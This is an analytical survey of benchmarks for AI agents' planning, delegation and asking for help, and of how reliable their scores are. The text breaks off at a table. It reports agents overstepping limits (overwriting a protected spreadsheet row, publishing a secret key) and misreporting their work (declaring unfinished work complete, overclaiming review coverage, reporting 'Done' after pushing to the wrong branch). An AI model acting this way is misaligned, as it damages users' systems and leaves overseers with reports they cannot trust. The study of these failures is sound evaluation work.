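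Before each run, software loads the user's records into these sites. Names, dates and amounts agree across emails, bank statements and earlier forms, except where a task includes a deliberate conflict. A careful agent cross-checks its sources, so an accidental discrepancy would waste its effort.

In some tasks, an email or chat message arrives while the agent is working. In others, the agent needs information that only the user has, and a simulated user answers its questions. At the end, the checker compares the final state of the files and websites with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The agent can satisfy them in any order. Programs determine most of the score, and a language model determines about 12% by answering yes-or-no questions.

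### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim for a trip to a conference and a talk at Stanford. The reimbursement policy is open on the screen, and the user says that receipts should be in the inbox, charges in the bank account and personal details in an earlier claim. The agent has to work out what the form requires and where to find each item.

| What the claim needs | Where the agent found it | Agent step |
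|---|---|---|
| An account code for each type of expense | The reimbursement policy | 9 |
| Dates and amounts | Receipts in the inbox | 10 to 102 |
| Employee number and cost centre | An earlier claim | 139 |
| Confirmation of the charges | The bank's list of travel payments | 249 |
| Three supporting documents | Files that the agent made from screenshots | 274 |

The receipts are adapted from real ones, which makes them harder to read correctly. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99, while an invented receipt might have shown only the total.

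The agent began the new claim at step 290, entered five expenses, attached its documents and submitted the claim at step 492. It earned a partial score of 0.76 and a binary score of zero because the location for a daily allowance was wrong and some images were missing from the attachments. The agent was apparently Claude Opus 4.7, since Yuan and colleagues describe the same errors when they discuss that model.

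This task tests planning in a way that a list of instructions would not. Each item is easy to find, but the agent has to use at step 290 what it read at step 9, and the employee number is in neither the request nor any email. The task is also meant to test revision and communication, with an email that arrives partway through and an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user. The published list of key steps includes neither, and a score of 0.76 does not show how the agent handled them.

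### Messages during the task and a simulated user

In another task, the agent fills in a purchase-order form for an accountant, following rules that a manager has posted in the team chat. While it works, new messages allow an exception for one camera, raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and change the approved supplier. The agent must work out which of its earlier decisions are now wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form in order but missed a late approval for a software purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row.

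The browser displays a notification when such a message arrives, so these tasks reveal little about whether an agent would notice a silent change.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the simulated user. To check its answers, Yuan and colleagues paused 20 tasks at 20 points each and had people review the replies. The reviewers found all of them reasonable, but reasonable replies are not necessarily realistic. The simulated user answers whenever the agent asks, so the agent never has to decide what to do while it waits.

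A simulated user should hand over documents as a person would, for example by attaching them to an email. In one visa task, the agent notices that the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000 although the programme costs $18,000, and it asks the user instead of submitting the form. The user supplies a new certificate. The agent raises a second concern because the new file is in a hidden folder under a random name and has the same account number, period and deposit date as the old one. Yuan and colleagues treat this as good judgement, and it may be, but the hidden folder looks like a by-product of how the sandbox delivers files, in which case the agent was suspicious of the test setup.

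Only ten of the 108 tasks have an environment that changes during the run, and only six require the agent to consult the user. An agent that failed all of these could still complete at least 85% of the benchmark, so the overall score barely measures either skill.

The separate results cover too few tasks to be very informative. Yuan and colleagues list changing environments among the agents' main weaknesses, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks with changing environments. That is a higher rate than on the benchmark as a whole, though their partial scores were slightly lower. Each completed one of the six tasks that require asking a question. Rerunning the ten tasks without the changes would show how much difficulty the changes add.

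### What agents achieved in OSWorld 2.0

The June results allowed up to 500 steps per task.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 averaged only about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it did not complete. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to its partial score, and the remaining 34.2 points come from the other 79.4% of tasks. These scores do not support Yuan and colleagues' description of strict completion as the hard "last mile", which suggests that agents usually came close.

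Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes and about 5% of those that would take between 137 and 163 minutes. None of the four models compared, which did not include Claude Opus 4.8, completed any of the 17 longest tasks. An agent with a 5% chance on each task would fail all 17 about 42% of the time, so this result does not establish a firm limit at 163 minutes, but it does make a high success rate on such tasks very unlikely.

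Yuan and colleagues also classified what agents were doing in each stretch of five steps. Recovering from and repairing errors took less than 7% of the effort for every model. This low share is concerning because in 90 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, the agent stopped too early or declared unfinished work complete. It was seriously short of steps or time in only one run, so it generally could have checked its work but didn't. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, and people then verified them.

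The checkpoints also miss some kinds of damage. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a machine-learning project and published the code with a secret access key still in it. It received a perfect score, and only a separate safety check revealed the leak. A sandbox meant to resemble a workplace needs such checks, since an employer would care more about the leak than about most of the checkpoints.

Scores have risen considerably since June. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and 41.7% of tasks completed on an August version of the benchmark. That run used modified tasks and grading, so it is not directly comparable with the June results. Sai, an agent from Simular, has a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28.3% of tasks at $15.70 per task. On a subset of the tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a partial score of 72.6% at roughly 40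 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than any of these models.

Agents also seem to get further on the tasks they don't finish. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1 and Sai each averaged about 62% of the credit on their incomplete tasks.

Readers should check which measure a score uses. Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed, while Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* ranks models by partial score, so the same run could appear as 42% in one place and 78% in another.

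### Why model-written tasks fell short

Writing 108 tasks of this length is slow, and a language model could propose thousands. When Yuan and colleagues tried generating tasks with a model, they found that the input files were unrealistic, the tasks strung together unrelated operations, and the scoring did not account for other ways to reach the goal.

The second problem makes a task long without making it hard to plan. Suppose a model proposes that the agent buy desks, resize a logo and book a restaurant. The agent can do these in any order, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In the expense claim, by contrast, an agent that skipped the policy would enter the wrong codes about 280 steps later.

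The scoring problem arises because people who write checkers tend to have one solution in mind. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the places along the way, an agent can earn the points with a driving route.

Yuan and colleagues therefore used model proposals only as a source of ideas. Trained annotators created about 90% of the final tasks after learning the software from tutorials and reading about real workflows. Two other people then completed each task, and several agents attempted it, which exposed solutions the annotator had not thought of. Their criticism of model-written tasks comes from experience, not a controlled comparison.

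To build the tasks in Odysseys, Jang and colleagues started with the browsing histories of 248 people. These mostly contained short errands, so GPT-5.4 combined related ones into 90 longer tasks. It also drafted 80 difficult tasks from examples, and the researchers wrote the remaining 30. People reviewed the tasks, but one of the easy ones still asks for a Brussels sprouts recipe, the availability of a green cooking pot and a video about installing a dishwasher part. Each errand is realistic, but the agent doesn't need a plan to connect them. The harder tasks are often better in this respect. For example, one asks the agent to compare ten banana bread recipes, choose the three most unusual and combine their strengths.

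### Odysseys: long tasks on the live web

The 200 tasks in Odysseys have about six rubric items each, which a language model judges from screenshots of the run. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 met every rubric item in 44.5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 33.5%. On the 109 hard tasks, the rates were 11.0% and 3.7%.

Claude Opus 4.6 often kept collecting information and never started on the document it was supposed to produce. In four of the seven tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored zero, it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then stopped after a few steps. Grading only the written plans would have given it credit for those four tasks, while grading only the results wouldn't have shown that the plans were sound.

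The 100-step limit may have caused some of the failures. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, transport, accommodation and local food at each, which leaves about three steps per stadium. Both models got stuck on the first stage of such tasks and scored zero. With better planning they might have rationed their steps, but no plan could have covered everything at a normal pace. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed many more tasks.

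### EverydayBench: fixing the requirements instead of the answer

On the live web, the right answer may change after the designer stores it. If a user wants a backpack for less than $75, many bags qualify today, but some will be sold out or more expensive next month. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) avoids the problem by using only questions whose answers do not change, which excludes any question that depends on current prices or availability.

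*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies criteria that any good answer must meet. Its 77 tasks, in areas such as shopping, travel, research and business, have an average of 7.6 criteria each. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studio flats to rent. A program recalculates the costs and compares them with the user's limits. A language model opens the listings the agent cited and checks the rent and the date each flat becomes available. A judge model then uses these findings and a rubric to rate each part of the result from 1 to 5, including how well the recommendation weighs the user's options. To pass, the agent needs at least 85% overall and no rating below 3.

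The tester still has to grade the work promptly. Huang and colleagues graded one set of answers three times, and the average score fell from 69% to 63% after 20 days and 61% after 30, because the web pages had changed. When three agents did the tasks afresh a month apart, their scores showed no general decline and their ranking stayed the same. The method can therefore compare agents fairly if the tester runs and grades them at about the same time.

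In the November 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 54.5% of tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 8 of the 12 planning tasks (66.7%), and Opus 5.5 passed 7 (58.3%). The two models took an average of seven to eight minutes per task, so these tasks test much shorter plans than those in OSWorld 2.0.

The failures are more informative than the ranking. In one task, a user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays asks for a quick market study. GPT-6 Sol mentioned that the property would have to be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allow such rentals, and if they don't, the rest of the study is useless.

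Huang and colleagues also checked the record of each run to see whether the agent had considered the missing point. In 55% of such cases across four high-scoring combinations of model and harness, the agent had looked into the point but then left it out of the result or put it where the user was unlikely to see it. A tester who read only the finished document would have concluded that the agent never considered it.

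### What realism adds, and what it only makes more expensive

For planning, the most useful kind of realism is information that the agent needs but the task doesn't list, such as the account codes in the policy or the rules on short rentals. This matters much more than a realistic screen. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best models scored 98% on 52 office tasks using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, they scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost. Artificial Analysis also tried to make the tasks harder, but found no way to do so that fairly separated the top models by browser skill.

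Visual realism can make planning harder to measure. In OSWorld 2.0, only 11% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were also easy for the agents, partly because some involve moving pop-ups or video editing. An agent may have a good plan and still fail because it clicks where a pop-up was a second ago. Testers who want to measure planning should leave such obstacles out or report them separately. Yuan and colleagues partly do this by recording whether each run reached a particular difficulty and whether that difficulty stopped it.

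To test revision, a sandbox needs to save the agent's commitments, such as bookings, and let the tester introduce changes at a chosen moment. Self-hosted copies of sites are better for this than the live web, where the tester can't time the changes and the agent usually has no booking to correct. An authentic receipt or a convincing page layout adds little to the test unless the agent has to go back and change something because of it.

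To test delegation, a sandbox needs someone who can take over part of the work. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 and the colleagues in TheAgentCompany supply information but do none of the job. Long, broad tasks at least give an agent work worth dividing. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 divide tasks among copies of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, and revise the division as results came in. Success on the long tasks in Odysseys rose from 8.5% for the smaller model alone to 34.0%, but on the short tasks in the first OSWorld it rose only from 43.8% to 48.5%. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts that several workers can make.

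A realistic desktop also makes handovers harder, which is useful for testing delegation. Each worker in this system has its own virtual machine, and once it finishes, another worker may be unable to see its open pages and files. The main agent therefore has to decide which findings and files to pass on. In a simpler test where every worker can see everything, it could skip this step without doing any worse.

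Spending on realism leaves less money for repeated runs and control conditions. At $72 per task, running Claude Opus 4.8 once through OSWorld 2.0 costs about $7,800, and three runs per task would cost more than $23,000. If direct access to the records halved the cost, as it did in the office tasks, a tester could run every task with and without the mid-task message for the same money.

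## How can delegation be tested?

A team of agents can succeed at a task without delegating well. Only a comparison with a single agent can show whether the main agent would have done equally well alone and for less money. In many team systems, a programmer also fixes the roles in advance, for example by having one agent do the research and another write the report. The main agent then doesn't decide whether to delegate or to whom.

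Common benchmarks also contain few tasks that a team could usefully divide. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 tasks each from GAIA, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work). Tasks that were single jobs or mostly serial work made up 98% of the GAIA and SWE-bench samples and 74% of the Terminal-Bench sample.

A test of delegation needs tasks where delegating helps and tasks where it doesn't, an agent that is free to choose whether to delegate, and a run in which the same model works alone.

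### MS-Eval: deciding whether to delegate

*MS-Eval*, published in October 2026, meets most of these conditions. It has 166 office tasks on locally hosted services, in much the same areas as Toolathlon's tasks. Its designers judged that 89 of the tasks warrant sub-agents and that a single agent can do the other 77 efficiently. For each of the 89, they wrote a reference division of work that specifies when to start sub-agents, which types to use, and what each should do.

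In one task, a student wants a spreadsheet and a slide deck about recent research papers. The reference division uses nine sub-agents in three waves, and the sub-agents within each wave work in parallel. Two sub-agents read a guide to writing surveys and look for candidate papers. The main agent picks five papers, and five sub-agents read one each. Two more then write the spreadsheet and the slides from the same set of facts, and the main agent checks that the files agree.

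Two rates measure whether an agent delegates at the right times:

under-delegation rate = tasks that warrant sub-agents but in which the agent used none ÷ 89

over-delegation rate = tasks that don't warrant sub-agents but in which the agent used at least one ÷ 77

Under-delegation and over-delegation rates should be read together, because an agent that always delegates has an under-delegation rate of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest under-delegation rate of eight models, 7.8%, but its over-delegation rate was 93.5%. It used sub-agents about as often on tasks that didn't need them as on tasks that did, so there is no evidence that it distinguished between them.

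A third measure, the match, compares the agent's division of work with the reference. A language model labels each sub-agent's job by function, such as reading course records or writing a spreadsheet, and software pairs the agent's jobs with those in the reference. Precision is the share of the agent's jobs that have a partner, and recall is the share of the reference jobs that do. The match is their harmonic mean:

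match = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GLM-5.3 had a precision of 46.4% and a recall of 56.9%, which gives a match of 51.1%.

The designers then compare the results with those of the same model working alone. For success rates, the formula is

utility = rate with delegation ÷ (rate with delegation + rate alone).

For steps and cost, where lower is better, the single agent's figure is the numerator. On all three measures, 50% means that delegation made no difference. The step count includes only the slowest sub-agent in each wave, since the others work at the same time.

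GLM-5.3's utilities were 50.8% for success, 52.7% for steps and 40.5% for cost, an average of 48.0%. On the tasks it completed, this works out to about 10% fewer steps at a 47% higher cost. The combined index is the match multiplied by the average utility:

0.511 × 0.480 ≈ 0.245

*MS-Eval* reports 24.6%, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The figure looks worse than it is, because an agent that matched the reference perfectly but got the same results as a single agent would score only 50%.

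| Model | Delegated when warranted | Delegated when not warranted | Match | Index | Change in success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% | 51.1% | 24.6% | +4.2 points |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 84.3% | 59.7% | 47.6% | 22.7% | +10.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.2% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 20.8% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | 17.9% | +10.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.1% | 50.6% | 37.0% | 16.9% | +1.2 points |
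| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% | 41.0% | 15.6% | −21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | −4.2 points |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 6.3% | +3.6 points |

The index can rank models differently from a ranking based on task completion and cost. Kimi K3's completion rate was 10.2 percentage points higher with sub-agents than without them, and it cost about $0.40 less per task. GLM-5.3 gained only 4.2 points and cost more, but it ranks first on the index because its delegation was closer to the reference.

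Some of the changes in success rate have nothing to do with sub-agents. *MS-Eval* compares 1,328 pairs of runs, one with sub-agents available and one without, and in 559 of them it attributes the outcome to the main agent working alone in both. The cause in those cases must be the different instructions or ordinary variation between runs. Across all eight models, 130 tasks went from failure to success when sub-agents were available, and 124 went from success to failure. Repeating each task several times in both settings would show how many of these changes are due to chance.

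The comparison between models also needs some caution because each ran at its default reasoning effort, which was medium for GPT-5.6 Sol and maximum for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The harness was a modified version of Kimi Code, made by the developer of Kimi K3, and its instructions included examples of delegation, which may have encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol to delegate too much. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that, on one set of prompts that neither required nor prohibited sub-agents, OpenAI's Codex agents never used them, while Claude Sonnet 5 did in 61 of 100 runs. An agent's tendency to delegate therefore depends partly on its harness.

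### Is the reference division the right standard?

*MS-Eval* also includes an oracle condition, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the reference division and had to follow it. Its match with the reference rose from 27.1%, when it had the same types of sub-agent but no reference, to 92.5%. Compared with working alone, the agent completed about the same share of tasks and took about 13% fewer steps, but its costs more than tripled.

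This result raises doubts about the reference as well as about delegation. The designers based each division on the task description, aiming to do as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory reading out of the main agent's context window. Both are sensible reasons to delegate, but neither guarantees a better result. A client in no hurry could reasonably conclude that most of the 89 tasks did not warrant sub-agents for this model, and that an agent with a high under-delegation rate was saving money. A stronger model might benefit more from delegation, but the oracle condition covers only this one.

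Which sub-agents count as necessary is also debatable. In a literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash started the five research sub-agents in the reference, then a sixth to write the report. *MS-Eval* counts the sixth as unnecessary. There is some justification for this, since the sixth took 70 steps and brought the total to 97, compared with 51 for the agent working alone. But in the student's survey, the reference includes sub-agents to write the spreadsheet and the slides.

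The student's request is also flawed because it leaves the agent almost nothing to decide about whether to delegate. It describes the task as multi-agent and specifies that one designated sub-agent should write each file.

Testers could instead run experiments to find out which tasks warrant delegation. They would run each task many times, with a single agent and with several different divisions of work, and decide how much weight to give time and money. A task would warrant sub-agents if one of the divisions reliably did better than the single agent after accounting for both. This would be expensive, and the answer would vary by model, because a weak model may need help with a job that a strong one can easily do alone. But the standard would rest on results, and an agent would not lose credit for finding a good division that the designers hadn't thought of.

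### DecisionBench: choosing the right model

The sub-agents in *MS-Eval* differ in their tools and instructions. *DecisionBench*, published in May 2026, tests whether an agent can choose among helpers that differ in ability. It uses 11 models from seven developers on tasks from GAIA, tau-bench and BFCL (a benchmark of calls to software functions). Each model takes a turn as the main agent and can use a tool to send a subtask to any of the other ten.

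The designers ran every model on a fifth of the tasks and recorded how well each did at seven skills, such as finding information or following a policy. On the remaining tasks, software identifies the skill the main agent was mostly using before it delegated, and ranks the other models by their record at that skill. The agent's score is the share of its delegations that went to the top-ranked model. An agent that chose at random from ten models would score about 10%.

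| What the main agent could learn about the others | Top-ranked model chosen | Delegations scored |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 |
| A summary of developers' claims and public rankings, in the prompt | 7.5% | 227 |
| Measured results, in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 |
| Assessments by two outside models, in the prompt | 15.5% | 233 |
| Measured results, available only on request | 29.5% | 122 |

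None of the four kinds of information changed average task quality by more than about one percentage point overall, and none of the changes was statistically significant. *DecisionBench* takes this as evidence that a benchmark needs to record the choices themselves, since the final scores would have hidden the differences between them.

But the better choices may have been too few to matter. When agents saw only model names, they picked the top-ranked model in about 48 of 339 delegations. When measured results were available only on request, they picked it in about 36 of 122. The rate roughly doubled, but the number of good choices fell because agents delegated much less. On tau-bench, they made only 89 delegation calls in 7,260 runs.

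The measure of a good choice is also rough. It uses the skill the agent needed before it delegated, which may differ from the skill the subtask needs. If an agent has been searching the web and then delegates a calculation, it should pick a model that is good at arithmetic, but the software may rank the candidates by how well they search. The rankings are based on little data. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's record for following policies comes from 11 tasks. The measure also gives no credit for picking a cheaper model that can do the job just as well.

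Some agents seemed to favour their own developer's models. GPT-5.5 sent 19 of its 52 delegations (about 37%) to the only other OpenAI model, compared with the 10% expected by chance, though this is a small sample. Claude models showed no such preference.

*DecisionBench* also estimates how much perfect delegation could improve the results. For each task, it replaces the agent's result with the success rate of the model that ranks highest on the main skill involved. This raises average quality by 15 points on tau-bench, 27 on GAIA and 31 on BFCL.

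The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent identifies the right skill and hands over the whole task, that the other model does as well as it did on the earlier tasks, that no information is lost in the handover, and that coordination adds no overhead. If the other model achieved only 70% of its earlier success rate, the gains would shrink to between 6 and 19 points. Picking the highest of several noisy averages also tends to exaggerate how good the chosen model is.

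A more basic problem is that handing over a whole task amounts to replacing the main agent. The largest gap was on GAIA, where MiniMax M2.5 scored 17% but would score an estimated 80% by handing tasks over. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93%, so it had almost nothing to gain. Using Gemini from the start could bring most of this improvement. The 15 to 31 points are better evidence that the models differ in ability than that delegating parts of a task would help. *DecisionBench* also can't show whether delegation beats working alone, because the main agent could call other models in every condition.

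### MAC-Bench: parts that have to fit together

In the office move, the specialist has to put the sockets where the desks will go. Two workers can each do an internally consistent job and still produce results that don't fit together. Chen and colleagues built 48 business and software tasks around such dependencies. Each task has three to ten substantial branches of work, and in most tasks the branches depend on each other's results or change the same records. The tasks don't prescribe roles, so a system can use one agent or many.

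Chen and colleagues compared a single agent with four team systems, using GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash with thinking turned off. Every system had the same token limit on a given task. No system completed more than three of the 48 tasks. The single agent met 17.7% of the goals with GPT-6 Luna and 21.9% with DeepSeek-Flash. One team system, Meta-Team, did slightly better, with 22.6% and 23.9%. The other three met between 5% and 10%.

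Meta-Team's small lead doesn't establish that a team is better, because Meta-Team had adapted itself to separate practice tasks beforehand and each system attempted each task only once. The other three give stronger evidence, because they did much worse than an agent working alone with the same model and token limit.

Chen and colleagues also examined 14 dependencies in nine business tasks. Meta-Team with DeepSeek-Flash satisfied 35.6% of them, produced inconsistent results for 8.9%, and failed to produce at least one of the two necessary results for 55.6%. When both results existed, they agreed about 80% of the time, so the main problem was unfinished work. Agents have few chances to show whether they can coordinate on a benchmark this difficult.

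In one task, Meta-Team's workers arranged bookings and calendar entries for 20 volunteers, but the dates disagreed for 11 of them. A correction reduced this to six. In another task, AOrchestra's workers each produced a consistent set of records, but 39 of the 48 inspections they scheduled contradicted the allocations they were meant to follow. Checking each worker's output separately would have missed these contradictions.

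### Multi-Agent Computer Use: parallel work and replanning

Team systems do better when a task divides easily and the main agent can change the division. Koh and colleagues tested a team system on Odysseys and OSWorld. Its main agent draws up a graph that links subtasks to those they depend on, and up to four workers, all copies of Qwen3.6-27B, run at once. Whenever a worker finishes, the main agent can add, remove or rewrite subtasks, or ask that worker to continue.

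| Benchmark | One agent | Team led by Qwen3.6-27B | Team led by Claude Opus 4.6 | Median time, one agent and Opus-led team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 162 and 110 minutes |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% | 39 and 55 minutes |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 19 and 34 minutes |
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 27 and 21 minutes |

The middle column is the most useful because the same model fills every role. On Odysseys, nearly all of the improvement remains without the stronger main agent, so dividing the work must have helped. On the other three benchmarks, most of the improvement disappears, which suggests the weaker model mainly benefited from Opus 4.6's guidance.

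The gains were largest where workers could gather information separately. Success on the price comparisons in WebTailBench-v2 rose from 3.7% to 33.9%. On the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, where most of the work is serial, success rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

Revising how a task was divided seemed to matter more than the initial division. Koh and colleagues tested this on 36 OSWorld tasks, with Opus 4.6 as the main agent and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the worker. The worker alone completed 25.0% of the tasks. Dividing each task once at the start raised this to 27.8%, or one more task. Allowing more revisions raised it to 47.2% and then 58.3%.

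Koh and colleagues also compared the team with a single agent that could try each task up to eight times and stopped as soon as the checker confirmed success. For the same number of worker actions, the team did better up to about 200 actions in total, after which both levelled off. Repeated attempts alone therefore don't explain the result. But this count excludes the main agent's reasoning, and the main agent, Opus 4.6, is a far stronger model than the worker it was correcting.

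Running workers in parallel mostly saved time. On the easy Odysseys tasks, going from one worker at a time to four cut the median time (excluding model response time) from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, while success rose from 53.3% to 60.4%.

These experiments are good evidence about when a team is useful, but they don't test the decision to delegate, because the main agent can't operate the computer itself. It has to start a worker even to switch a program from a dark theme to a light one.

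### The quality of the brief

None of these benchmarks directly scores the instructions a sub-agent receives. In *MS-Eval*, a one-line brief and a thorough one count equally as a match if they assign the same job. But vague briefs misdirected sub-agents in Anthropic's early research system. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), they can also lead sub-agents to investigate facts the main agent has already confirmed.

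*SwarmBench* (2026) includes criteria for judging the brief. For example, the task should be concrete and bounded, and a role such as "help me think" counts as a failure. Criteria like these can identify a vague brief, but a judge may not notice when a clear, well-written brief leaves out an essential fact.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) has a more exact method for one kind of fact, the field names that a finished program must use. In the system it examines, the main agent writes a brief describing the programming job for a sub-agent that sees nothing else of the conversation. Software can check whether the brief includes the required names. The method assigns each failure to one of three causes, which also apply to an installer who drills into the wall that the landlord has protected.

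| Cause | What happened in the office move |
|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | The agent knew about the ban but left it out of the brief |
| Elicitation gap | The agent never found out about the ban |
| Implementation error | The brief mentioned the ban, and the installer drilled anyway |

This requires a fact that is easy to recognise in the text. *AppSci-Bench* acknowledges that the loss of other context, such as the rules of a field or a client's answers, is harder to measure.

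Testers could measure the overall effect of a brief with an oracle condition that changes only the brief. They would give the same sub-agent first the main agent's brief and then a complete one written by an expert. If the sub-agent did much better with the expert's brief, the main agent's brief would be the problem.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that plays eight lives and keeps its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each play one life and pass on a 300-character note. The handoff loss is the difference between their results. Further controls separate the effect of changing agents from the effects of compressing the history once and of compressing it repeatedly. Delegation involves at least two such compressions, because the main agent condenses what it knows into a brief and the sub-agent condenses its work into a report.

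### Checking the work that comes back

The main agent often sees only the sub-agent's report. In *MS-Eval*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 45 tasks alone that it failed when sub-agents were available. In 33 of them, the cause was a sub-agent's failure or unchecked output that spread to the rest of the work. In one case, a sub-agent assigned to analyse teaching assistants' workloads took a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. Other sub-agents relied on it to create a spreadsheet, a Notion page and an email. The run failed after 41 steps, while the same model working alone had succeeded in 21.

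A report can mislead even if the work behind it is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the code to the wrong branch, so the user did not get the change they wanted. A main agent that asked for the test results would have received accurate ones and still been misled.

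Delegation does not necessarily make the final report less honest. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable could choose whether to use sub-agents when reviewing large collections of files. When they left a review incomplete, they explicitly claimed to have done more than they had in 56% of cases with sub-agents and 74% of cases without. But they delegated more in some scenarios than in others, which may explain the difference.

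Testers could directly measure how well the main agent checks delegated work by replacing a sub-agent's result with one that contains a known error. In the office move, the installer might report that all 40 sockets work but attach readings for only 28. Testers would count how often the main agent noticed before it placed the desks. Some runs should contain a correct report, so that an agent that redoes everything doesn't get the best score.

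### Handing a decision back to a person

Sometimes an agent should return a decision to the person who assigned the work. The sandboxes with a simulated user and VibeLifeBench's list of permitted actions test this only in passing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests it directly. In its tasks, some information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and the agent discovers this only as it works. The score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that address a real obstacle and the share of obstacles that the agent asks about.

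If a task has five obstacles, an agent that asks ten questions and covers four of the obstacles scores 53%. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers all five scores only 18%, so it can't do well by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues found that coding agents that solved complex tasks with complete instructions did very badly when the instructions had gaps. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of the score improved both its questions and its results.

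An agent may also need to hand back a decision when it has all the facts but is unsure of its judgement. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tests this on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, and reports that models misjudge their own accuracy and differ in how confident they have to be before acting. As with checking a fact, asking is worthwhile if the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the cost of asking. If choosing the wrong installer would cost the client $2,000 and a question takes $30 of the client's time, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time should ask. It will go ahead, though, if it believes it is wrong only 1% of the time.

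How much a question burdens a person also depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies the case where one person supervises several agents. An agent that asks early can continue with other parts of its task while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Tests in which simulated users reply immediately can't evaluate these choices.

Agents are tested even less on giving a person part of the work, rather than just a question. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general protocol by which agents can recruit people, pay them, set their priorities and verify what they do. It also warns that requests for approval can arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. A checker that only counts questions would give credit to an agent that signs the installer's contract and then asks the client to approve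 the choice.

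## How far can the scores be trusted?

A score can be misleading because the checker judged some runs wrongly, or because other tasks, another attempt or a different harness would have produced a different result. Both problems affect any comparison of how well agents plan, revise and delegate.

### Good work marked as failure

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures in July 2026 and also measured how often the benchmarks' verdicts were wrong. Of these runs, 57 came from OSWorld and the rest from WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people who had not seen the models' labels then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed.

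The benchmarks' scores were wrong in 15.3% of the runs. The checker rejected good work in 10.7%, and the task was broken in 4.7%. In a WebArena task about a books forum, for example, the checker marked an agent as failing even though it had listed the right posts. One of the broken tasks, from OSWorld, involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The 95% interval for the overall rate of wrong verdicts runs from 10% to 22%. The rates for individual benchmarks are much less certain because the samples are small: five of 23 verdicts were wrong for WebArena, and none of 24 for WorkArena.

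The 15.3% error rate is a share of failures, so it can't simply be added to an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks. At the audit's rates, about six of its 60 failures would really be successes and three would be broken tasks. Crediting the six and dropping the three raises its score to 46 out of 97, or about 47%. The true figure could still be lower than 40%, because Dong and colleagues did not examine any runs marked as successes.

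They sorted the 122 genuine failures by the first decisive mistake.

| First decisive mistake | Share | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
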